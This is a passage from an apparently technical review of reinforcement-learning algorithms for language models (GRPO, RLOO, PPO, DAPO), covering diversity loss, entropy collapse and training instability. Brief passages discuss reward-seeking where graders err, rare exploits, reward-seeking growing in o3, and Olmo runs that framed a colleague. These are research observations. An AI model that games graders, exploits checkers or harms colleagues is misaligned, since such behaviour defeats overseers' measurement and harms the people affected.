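The algorithm might matter where the grader makes mistakes, because that is where seeking reward and doing the task as intended lead to different behavior. With large groups, GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the policy seldom solves. If guessing what the grader will reward succeeds mainly on problems too hard to solve honestly, GRPO should strengthen reward-seeking more than RLOO would. If it succeeds mainly on problems of medium difficulty, the difference should be smaller or reversed. Apollo Research could test this by applying its framework, Trait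 Selection Decomposition, to both algorithms on the same set of environments.

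## Does any algorithm prevent the loss of diversity?

No algorithm tested so far reliably prevents the loss of diversity. RLOO reduces diversity less than GRPO does in some experiments, apparently because it doesn't reuse old responses. But in a comparison of six algorithms on mathematics, the length of training mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The largest gains in diversity have come from changing the reward.

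The loss of diversity predates GRPO. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback often reduces the variety of a model's outputs, according to *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* by Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues.

### Four measures of variety

The cheapest measure is *entropy*, the policy's uncertainty about the next token:

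$$H(s)=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when only one token is possible and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over all the tokens in a batch, and this average reflects wording more than content. A model that always tells the story of the brave little rabbit, but in different words each time, has high entropy, while a model that picks one of eight plots with its first token and then writes that plot the same way every time has an entropy of only 0.002 per token over a 1,000-token story.

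A more direct measure is variety across samples for one prompt. Researchers can count the distinct answers in 500 attempts, or measure how much the answers differ in wording or meaning. Variety across prompts is a separate measure, and it is low in a model that opens every reply with the same compliment, even if its replies to any single prompt differ.

For problems with a checkable answer, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. One model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@10 scores are 99.9% and 50%. Pass@k therefore shows whether rare successes survive training. It doesn't show whether a model knows several ways to succeed, because a model that always writes the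 same correct proof gets a perfect score.

### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective often asks for a narrow policy. Their argument follows from the ratio between two answers under the usual target:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

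If the reference model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and both receive the full reward, the exponential is 1 and the target probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1 for any β. GRPO's fixed point also keeps this ratio, since answers with equal rewards have equal average advantages.

When the rewards differ slightly, a weak penalty makes the target distribution very narrow. With β at 0.001, an extra 0.01 of reward for A multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 22,000, so B appears once in 200,000 answers. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

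They also find that reversing the direction of the KL penalty doesn't prevent the loss of diversity, although many researchers expect it to. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), by contrast, attributes falling pass@k to the usual direction. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual direction worked better on mathematics, perhaps because the other direction kept entropy too high.

A narrow target explains why a rare correct answer stays rare, but not why it becomes rarer or why pass@k falls. With rewards of 0 or 1, the usual target raises the success rate on every problem that the reference model can sometimes solve, so pass@k should rise for every $k$. If pass@k falls, the cause must be how training moves the policy.

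### How updates narrow a policy further

Even an exact policy gradient can make a rare correct answer rarer. Consider a policy with a separate parameter for each possible response and no KL penalty. Each update changes the parameter for response $y$ in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big)$$

where $J$ is the average reward. The push on a correct answer is therefore proportional to how often the policy already gives it. If the policy starts with A at 45%, B at 5% and wrong answers at 50%, A's parameter at first rises nine times as fast as B's. Following the gradient in very small steps gives these results:

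| Success rate | Answer A | Answer B | B's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 99% | 97.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The objective doesn't require this, because any mixture of A and B earns the same reward. RLOO and GRPO would follow the same path at different speeds, since both give A and B the same average advantage. A KL penalty would bring the ratio back to nine to one only if training continued long enough. In a real network, shared parameters could strengthen or weaken the effect.

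Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive a more general rule that entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are mostly those the policy already favours. In their experiments, the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an alignment post from 2023, had already attributed mode collapse to the update rule. It proposed a different advantage that shrinks to zero once the network's value predictions are consistent, so that no action is reinforced without limit.

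Sampling adds to the problem. When B has a probability of 5%, about two-thirds of groups of eight samples contain no B, and an update from such a group can strengthen A but not B. Chance can then make B so rare that the policy stops producing it, and no later reward will bring it back. Clipping also slows the rise of rare tokens, and reusing a batch for several updates moves the policy further based on the same few samples.

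### Six algorithms on the same problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared six algorithms by training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. All the runs used the same software, eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. The one algorithm not yet described here, ReMax, takes its baseline from the score of the response that the model considers most likely. These are the results on 821 test problems:

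| Algorithm | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |

Every algorithm more than doubled pass@1, but none raised pass@256 by more than 0.6 points. The best and worst pass@256 results differ by 2.7 points, or about 22 problems. The table gives only one result per algorithm, so the ranking may change in repeat runs. DAPO came last, although its higher upper clipping limit is meant to preserve variety.

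Longer training had a larger effect. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's pass@1 on the test problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while its pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% before training to 64.3% at step 450, so the model lost the ability to solve some of the problems it was training on.

Sampling may explain part of this loss. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is 72%. But about 96% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and those groups produce no update. In 450 steps, training reaches each problem about 29 times. If the success rate stayed the same, there would be a 31% chance that none of the attempts at that problem succeeded. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems would keep changing the parameters the model uses to solve this one.

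In two further tests by Yue and colleagues, simple remedies did not solve the problem. A weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) left pass@1 about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. They also raised the trained model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its entropy matched the original model's. This improved pass@k slightly but did not restore it to the original level, so low entropy was only part of the cause.

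### Does entropy fall equally fast under every algorithm?

The two main studies disagree. Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families with GRPO, REINFORCE and PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps. Entropy fell sharply under all three. In the first twelfth of training it dropped by 73%, while the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ closely followed

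$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. On this account a model buys performance with entropy, and performance can't rise above $b-a$, the value it reaches when entropy runs out.

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model writes code to operate simulated apps. Training with GRPO removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy, while training with RLOO removed considerably less.

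Their comparison also included LOOP, which is GRPO without normalisation. LOOP behaved much like GRPO, so normalisation can't explain the gap. The main remaining difference is that RLOO made one update per batch, while LOOP went through each batch twice in smaller pieces, with clipping. Petrenko and colleagues attribute the extra loss to this reuse of old responses. They add that RLOO can also lose a lot of entropy if the model's most likely answers are usually already correct when training starts. This may be why Cui and colleagues saw a sharp fall under every algorithm.

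The number format can also reduce diversity. Many programs store log-probabilities in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes PPO's probability ratios too large on average. Tokens then hit the upper clipping limit too early and the lower limit too late, which narrows the policy. Although the rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose rapidly instead of collapsing when they corrected the rounding and also trained in a more precise 16-bit format. A comparison between algorithms could therefore depend on a default setting in the training software. RLOO with one update per batch has no ratio to clip, so the rounding had no measurable effect on it.

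Training data also affect entropy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards can lower entropy when the prompts cover a narrow range, such as only mathematics, and raise it when the range is broad.

More entropy doesn't always make a better model. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training but still reached 71% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 77% for DAPO. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) finds that performance is best at an intermediate level of entropy.

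### Adjusting the update

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, and the difference compounds over batches. A token with a probability of 1% that hit the limit in ten batches in a row would reach about 6% under the old limit and 12% under the new one.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that DAPO's higher limit prevents collapse but not a later stall in performance. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, DAPO kept more entropy than GRPO, but in some runs its entropy rose out of control. They therefore tried adjusting the limit during training. Their version, ADAPO, starts from DAPO's limit of 1.28, raises it in small steps while entropy is below its starting level, and lowers it while entropy is above that level, keeping the limit between 1.2 and 1.32. A second method, REPO, changes the advantages instead of the limits, giving more credit to rare tokens in correct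 answers and penalising rare tokens in wrong answers less. Both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the algorithms they modified.

Cui and colleagues instead restrict the small share of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradient for some of these tokens, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for the code, the methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, warns that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't prevent every case.

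These methods may matter most when a model has to learn something else afterwards. Petrenko and colleagues took models trained on mathematics and trained them further on AppWorld, and also did the reverse. In both cases, models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO still explored and did better.

### Rewarding variety

If the target is narrow, a better update will only reach it more faithfully. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward. Their method, MARA, gives a bonus to good answers that the reference model seldom produces. For two correct answers with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bonus that makes them equally likely is

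$$\beta\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

or 0.088 points when β is 0.04. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

This bonus is designed for the usual target. Under the original GRPO, the rarer answer would score higher than the common one in every group containing both, and normalisation would remove any effect of the gap's size. By Vojnovic and Yun's formula, with groups of two and the same β, the policy would end up giving the rare answer 96% of the time, making it about as narrow as before but in favour of the other answer.

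*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. Training then settles only when this ratio is the same for every outcome, so probabilities end up proportional to rewards. Two equally good answers would be equally likely. The drawback is that an answer that earns half the reward of another would still appear half as often.

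Anschel and colleagues keep GRPO's update but calculate rewards from the whole group. Their method, GAPO, was designed for prompts with a list of $L$ equally valid answers. A valid answer that makes up a fraction $f$ of the valid answers in its group earns

$$1-\Big(f-\frac1L\Big)$$

and an invalid answer earns −1. If a model must name one of eight planets and picks Mars in six of eight attempts, each Mars earns 0.375, while a planet named once earns 1.

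Qwen2.5 models trained only on choosing from lists then answered open questions in ten categories, such as naming a city, 500 times each. The 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 24 different answers before training and 147 afterwards. Its creative writing also became more varied. Across eight tasks, including haikus, jokes and short stories, the average distance in meaning between two outputs rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Accuracy on standard tests changed little overall, although the strict score on grade-school mathematics fell from 83.5% to 77.2% while a more lenient score rose.

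These changes are much larger than any difference between algorithms in Yue and colleagues' comparison, though the two studies measured different things. They are also good evidence that GRPO's update doesn't inevitably destroy diversity.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Another approach is to train directly for pass@k. Differentiating $1-(1-p)^k$ shows that this objective weights a small improvement on each problem by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The table compares this weight with those from earlier objectives.

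| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO, large groups | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 0.000004 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy problems. A pass@4 objective gives almost no weight to problems the model already solves, so training is less likely to perfect them at the expense of others.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out the best policy for pass@k with a KL penalty. It has the same form as the usual target, but β is replaced by

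$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

where $p^*$ is the success rate of that best policy. The penalty is therefore stronger on easy problems. With β at 0.04 and $k$ at 4, a problem that the reference model solves half the time has a target success rate of 77%, and one that it solves 1% of the time has a target of 63%. The usual target is almost 100% for both. Training for pass@k thus gives up some accuracy on single attempts, which is a poor trade for a user who will read only one answer.

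Matrenok and colleagues use this result to adapt existing algorithms. They estimate the reference model's success rate on each problem once, before training. They trained an OLMo model and a Qwen model on mathematics and tested them on the 2026 AIME competition. Ordinary training helped most with a single attempt, and its advantage shrank with more attempts. Training with $k$ above 1 usually gained less on a single attempt but did better with many. The same pattern appeared with two quite different algorithms, and with GRPO on programming problems.

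In their formula, the new β is the same for every answer to a given problem, so two correct answers that start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 keep that ratio. Training for pass@k protects success on hard problems, but it doesn't protect less common correct answers.

### Would a minority view survive?

Suppose a model answers a contested moral question with view A 90% of the time and view B 10%. If the reward model scores both views equally, these shares stay the same under both the usual target and GRPO's fixed point. If it scores A 0.02 higher and β is 0.04, B falls to 6.3% under the usual target and to 0.4% under GRPO with groups of two. Random differences between answers would soften GRPO's effect, as they did for bullet points. The strength of the penalty, β, matters at least as much as the algorithm. With β at 0.001, B would appear about once in four billion answers even under the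 usual target.

Good behaviour can also fade simply because it started out rare. A medical chatbot might occasionally ask a useful question before giving advice, and earn no more reward for it than for a sound answer given straight away. This habit could fade, like answer B in the earlier calculation.

Protecting every rare answer would be a mistake, because some are exploits. Under the usual target, a rare exploit stays rare relative to correct solutions, even if the checker gives both full marks. A method that makes all high-scoring answers equally likely would remove that protection, since it would promote rare ways to cheat along with rare insights. GAPO's assumption that all valid answers should be equally likely suits a request to name a planet better than a request for an opinion, since few people would want a model to present every view of vaccines equally often.

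There is little direct evidence on any of this. Outside mathematics, code and tool use, the experiments described here cover lists, open questions, creative writing and molecules, and compare a changed reward with an unchanged one or with the untrained model. None of them measures how often models still express minority opinions after training with PPO, RLOO and GRPO. Petrenko and colleagues' experiments with a second task suggest that a model that has lost its variety may also learn new behaviour less easily. If so, developers may find it harder to restore a view or habit that training has removed.

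## Which algorithms are unstable, and does instability change what is learned?

All five algorithms can become unstable. Some causes differ between algorithms, but one of the most damaging affects all five. The software that samples responses computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. When researchers removed most of that mismatch, several algorithms without a critic performed almost identically, so some of the apparent differences between algorithms came from how well each one tolerated the mismatch. It is much less clear whether instability also changes a model's character, because most experiments measured only reward and accuracy.

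### Bias and noise

An update can differ from the true gradient because of noise, which varies between updates and averages out in a larger batch, or because of bias, which pushes every update in the same wrong direction whatever the batch size. REINFORCE's error is mostly noise, because it usually draws one response per prompt and has a crude baseline. PPO's critic reduces the noise but can add bias when λ is below 1. In A2C, where λ is 1, a poor critic only adds noise.

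Long responses make PPO depend more on its critic. With λ at 0.95 and a response of 1,000 tokens, the actual score has a weight of $0.95^{999}$, or about $6\times10^{-23}$, in the first token's advantage. The rest comes from the critic's predictions. Some newer versions of PPO therefore raise λ as responses get longer.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe the trade-off with two numbers. The *alignment* $c$ measures how closely an algorithm's average update points along the true gradient, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The *noise scale* $\nu$ measures how much single-response estimates scatter around that average. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected agreement with the true gradient is roughly

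$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose an estimate with a critic has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while one without a critic has an alignment of 0.98 and a noise scale of 1,000.

| Responses per batch | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The critic helps until the batch reaches about 1,700 responses. Beyond that, its bias adds more error than it removes by reducing noise. Wei and colleagues measured the bias and the noise in simulated robotics, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula closely predicted the agreement. In a task with a running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as attempts lengthened from five actions to 200, so longer tasks need larger batches.

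### When responses score alike

A group of responses with identical rewards gives RLOO and GRPO no learning signal, which wastes computation but doesn't destabilise training by itself. Training can become unstable when the rewards are nearly identical and the algorithm divides by their standard deviation.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, this can't do much harm, because the lowest possible advantage is −2.65, when only one response fails. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch has no such limit. If 1% of responses in a large batch fail, the standard deviation is 0.1 and each failure gets an advantage of about −10. In *Part I*, a study of common training techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw this happen on easy problems. The spread of rewards soon became very small, and updates became too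 large. Removing the division made training steadier and the model more accurate, but it made little difference on hard problems, where the spread stayed wide.

DAPO replaces uniform groups by sampling new ones. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found that this sampling added more than 25% to the time per step without improving accuracy. Training became clearly steadier when the group size increased from two responses to four, and slightly steadier when it increased from four to eight.

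### Experts that change between updates

Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A small change in the parameters can make the router choose different experts. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced GSPO, reports that about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed after each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

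This affects the ratio of new to old probability that PPO and GRPO use when they make several updates per batch. For some tokens, the two probabilities come from partly different networks, so the ratio can jump even though the model's general behaviour has hardly changed. *What Broke & Why* reports that a plain GRPO run on such a model failed at step 10.

GSPO smooths out these jumps by using a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token's ratio rises to 5 in a response of 1,000 tokens and the others stay at 1, the mean rises only to 1.0016. But the clipping limits must be much tighter, because a limit of 1.2 on the mean would let the whole response become about $10^{79}$ times more probable before clipping took effect.

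GSPO's benefit may come mostly from clipping whole responses rather than from its smoother ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of GSPO on a similar model, with and without the ratio as a weight on the update. Both versions clipped whole responses, and their learning curves mostly overlapped.

### Two programs with the same parameters

Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router picks.

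The mismatch undermines the proof that a baseline is harmless. Write $\mu$ for the probabilities in the sampling program and $\pi$ for those in the training program. The baseline's average contribution to the update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=b\sum_y\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\pi(y)$$

This is zero when the two programs agree and generally nonzero when they differ. So the mismatch adds bias as well as noise for every algorithm in the family.

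*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch with a sampling program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. Its first test used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so stale responses and clipping could not affect the result. With the ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved for 280 steps, and then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the exact sampler, the reward reached 0.753. GRPO on a smaller model also collapsed with the ordinary sampler and stayed stable with the exact one, across three random seeds.

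In a further check, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way after an update with the ordinary sampler, compared with none with the exact sampler. A probability moved the wrong way if it fell when the advantage was positive or rose when the advantage was negative.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to rounding in the bfloat16 number format. FP16 uses the same amount of memory but is eight times as precise. They tested both formats on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them.

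In bfloat16, a form of Dr. GRPO reached 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before collapsing, a difference due only to software. A version that corrected for the mismatch over whole responses stayed stable and reached 95%, but learned slowly. In FP16, even a simple policy gradient reached about 99%, and Qi and colleagues call the remaining differences between algorithms "almost indistinguishable". None of these algorithms had a critic, so the result doesn't show that PPO would behave the same way.

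Precision may not fully explain the instability. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that a sudden increase in response length was an early warning of collapse, and stabilised training by lowering the learning rate when this happened. It argues that the mismatch between training and inference grows with noisy updates and the model's own changes. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds instead that the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly fixed, and treats stale responses as a separate source that needs a different correction. A lower learning rate could help in either case, because biased updates would build up less.

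### How far apart must two runs be?

Repeating a run with a new random seed changes its result, so a comparison between algorithms needs an estimate of that variation. If results vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Chance alone will keep that difference below

$$1.96\times\sqrt2\,\sigma\approx2.77\,\sigma$$

If scores are normally distributed across runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, two runs of the same algorithm differ by less than $2.77\,\sigma$ 95% of the time. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses this threshold to compare single runs. With $n$ runs of each algorithm, the threshold for the difference between their averages falls to $2.77\,\sigma/\sqrt n$.

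*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), *PRIOR* (2026) and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) each repeated reinforcement learning runs three times, which gives rough estimates of σ.

| Study | Model and test | σ, in points | Gap needed between single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* | 0.6 billion parameters, average of maths tests | 0.9 | 2.5 |
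| | 4 billion, average of maths tests | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| | 4 billion, AIME alone (30 problems) | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion, questions about images, two starting models | 0.2 and 1.1 | 0.5 and 3.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion, programming | 0.7–1.0 | 1.9–2.8 |
| | 32 billion, programming | up to 0.5 | up to 1.4 |

Papers often give an error bar that reflects only the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the variation from the choice of questions.

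Some differences between algorithms do pass this test. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), VEPO, a method designed to improve exploration, beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points on all three seeds at two model sizes. Results varied by only about half a point between seeds.

The gap between the best and worst of several algorithms must be larger before it suggests more than chance, because the extremes of six runs are usually further apart than two runs chosen in advance. For six runs, the threshold is about 4σ. In the earlier comparison of six algorithms by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 ranged over 4.3 points and pass@256 over 2.7. If σ was about one point, only the pass@1 range exceeds the threshold, and only slightly.

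### Are PPO's safeguards necessary?

In 2024, PPO was the standard algorithm for training on human preferences. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that its safeguards against large, noisy updates are mostly unnecessary when training starts from a capable pretrained model.

They trained models to summarise posts and hold conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's answer to the reference answer from the dataset.

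| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

With four responses, RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. Those gaps are far larger than the seed variation in the studies above, although preference scores may vary more than accuracy does. REINFORCE's three-point lead on summaries is weak evidence because, with 1,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts alone could produce a gap of about four points.

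Ahmadian and colleagues also compared RLOO with RAFT, which trains only on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, after adding random errors to the reward model's output. RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO at the higher noise levels, because an error can put the wrong response first and RAFT discards the rest. The test didn't include PPO, so it doesn't show that RLOO tolerates noise better than PPO. Random errors also average out over many responses, unlike a consistent flaw such as a preference for flattery. Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study how far each algorithm over-optimises a flawed reward model.

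### Simpler recipes for reasoning

By 2025 GRPO had many variants, and their developers gave conflicting advice. Liu and colleagues tested common techniques in one framework and found that the best choice often depended on the starting model. Averaging the loss over all tokens helped models that had only been pretrained, but averaging within each response usually worked better for models that already followed instructions. Raising the upper clipping limit helped the instruction-following models, but it did little for the pretrained-only models or made them worse.

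Lite PPO combines two techniques that had worked well on pretrained models. One subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and the other averages the loss over all tokens. Despite its name, Lite PPO has no critic, though it does use PPO's clipped loss. On Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, it reached higher average accuracy than GRPO and DAPO. With the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO collapsed after their peak, while Lite PPO kept improving.

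A collapse is stronger evidence than a small gap in final scores, but the published settings list only one seed. The recipe also divides by the batch's spread, which the study itself found can destabilise training on easy problems. This may work better than dividing by each group's spread and still not be the best option.

Lian compared PPO, GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Lian then evaluated the models on four tests they hadn't been trained on.

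| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without replacement sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| Competition maths | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

Lian concludes that DAPO is the most effective. But if σ is about one point, as in other small models, two single runs must differ by 2.8 points to be distinguishable. Only DAPO's lead over PPO on the first and last tests is that large, and only just. PPO and GRPO are indistinguishable here. Tuning also mattered, since raising GRPO's β from 0.01 to 0.04 significantly reduced accuracy on the training task.

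### The return of the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues studied short answers, with a limit of 512 tokens on the prompt and response together. Models now work on tasks that take tens of thousands of tokens, where it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which step went wrong. Several recent papers have therefore gone back to using a critic. Wei and colleagues point out that these papers usually compare it with GRPO at only one batch size, and that the choice of batch size could determine which method does better.

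The comparison covered more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and used the same rule for handling probability ratios in PPO and GRPO. On mathematics, with a three-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of four or 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. The versions that relied most on the critic fell behind, as the formula above predicts.

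In the second setting, a model ran commands on a computer for up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 or 512, and the algorithms tied at 2,048. PPO with the smallest batch matched GRPO with a batch four times as large, using about a quarter of the computation. Each setting had only one training run, so the error bars don't include variation between seeds.

Unlike an ordinary critic, the one Wei and colleagues used was trained in advance and had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer. GRPO also normalised rewards within groups, while PPO normalised them over the batch, so the critic wasn't the only difference. Still, the results explain how Ahmadian and colleagues could find PPO's critic harmful while later researchers found one useful, because the studies used different tasks, batch sizes and values of λ.

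### Different behaviour or only failed training?

A run that collapses provides little evidence about what a model values, because developers usually discard it or go back to an earlier checkpoint. But that choice can affect the finished model. Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 grew as training continued, and some exploits appear only late in a run. An unstable algorithm could therefore produce a better-behaved model because its developers had to stop training sooner. Fixing the instability would remove this protection by letting them train for longer.

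Noise and bias should also affect behaviour differently. Noise mainly makes repeated runs differ, so a noisier algorithm may produce a wider range of characters without changing the average one. The committal effect described earlier is an exception, because large random steps can trap a policy on a worse option. Bias can move every run in the same direction. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* argues that the mismatch changes what training optimises, because the update improves the training program's version of the policy while users get the sampling program's version. Nobody has shown that this favours any particular trait.

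The trained models differ visibly in some of their behaviour. In the dialogue experiment with Llama, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. Lian found that with a weak KL penalty, GRPO's answers became shorter and some left out the reasoning. Lian attributes this to GRPO's averaging within each response, which is part of its formula rather than a sign of instability. The cause of PPO's short replies is less clear, but the difference in length is larger than many of the gaps in accuracy.

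Qi and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difference in performance between algorithms disappears once training is stable, but models that perform similarly might still behave differently. In the gene experiment described earlier, models trained with GRPO were as accurate as those trained with the other algorithms but far more overconfident.

Testing this would take more runs than comparing accuracy, because behaviour can vary more between seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, accuracy at 32 billion parameters varied by at most half a point, but the rates of particular program failures had standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points. The two Olmo runs that framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time imply a standard deviation of about 18 points, though an estimate from two runs is crude. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 50 runs of each algorithm for an 80% chance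 of detecting a true difference of ten points. If the standard deviation were 3.3 points, two or three runs of each would be enough.

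## How large is the algorithm's effect beside data, reward and model scale?

On accuracy tests, the choice of algorithm usually matters less than model size, and sometimes less than numerical precision. Nobody has measured its effect on values as systematically. Changes to the reward or the data have had large effects on bad behaviour, but the one large difference between algorithms comes from an experiment too different from the others for the effect sizes to be compared.

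### A benchmark of training methods

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026) makes the most direct case that the algorithm matters little. Li implemented 51 training methods in one program with shared data handling and tests, and used it for about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Most of the methods Li tested are relatives of direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no reward model and usually samples no new responses during training. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Rearranging the formula for the usual target policy gives the reward in terms of that policy:

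$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

$Z$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO therefore treats

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

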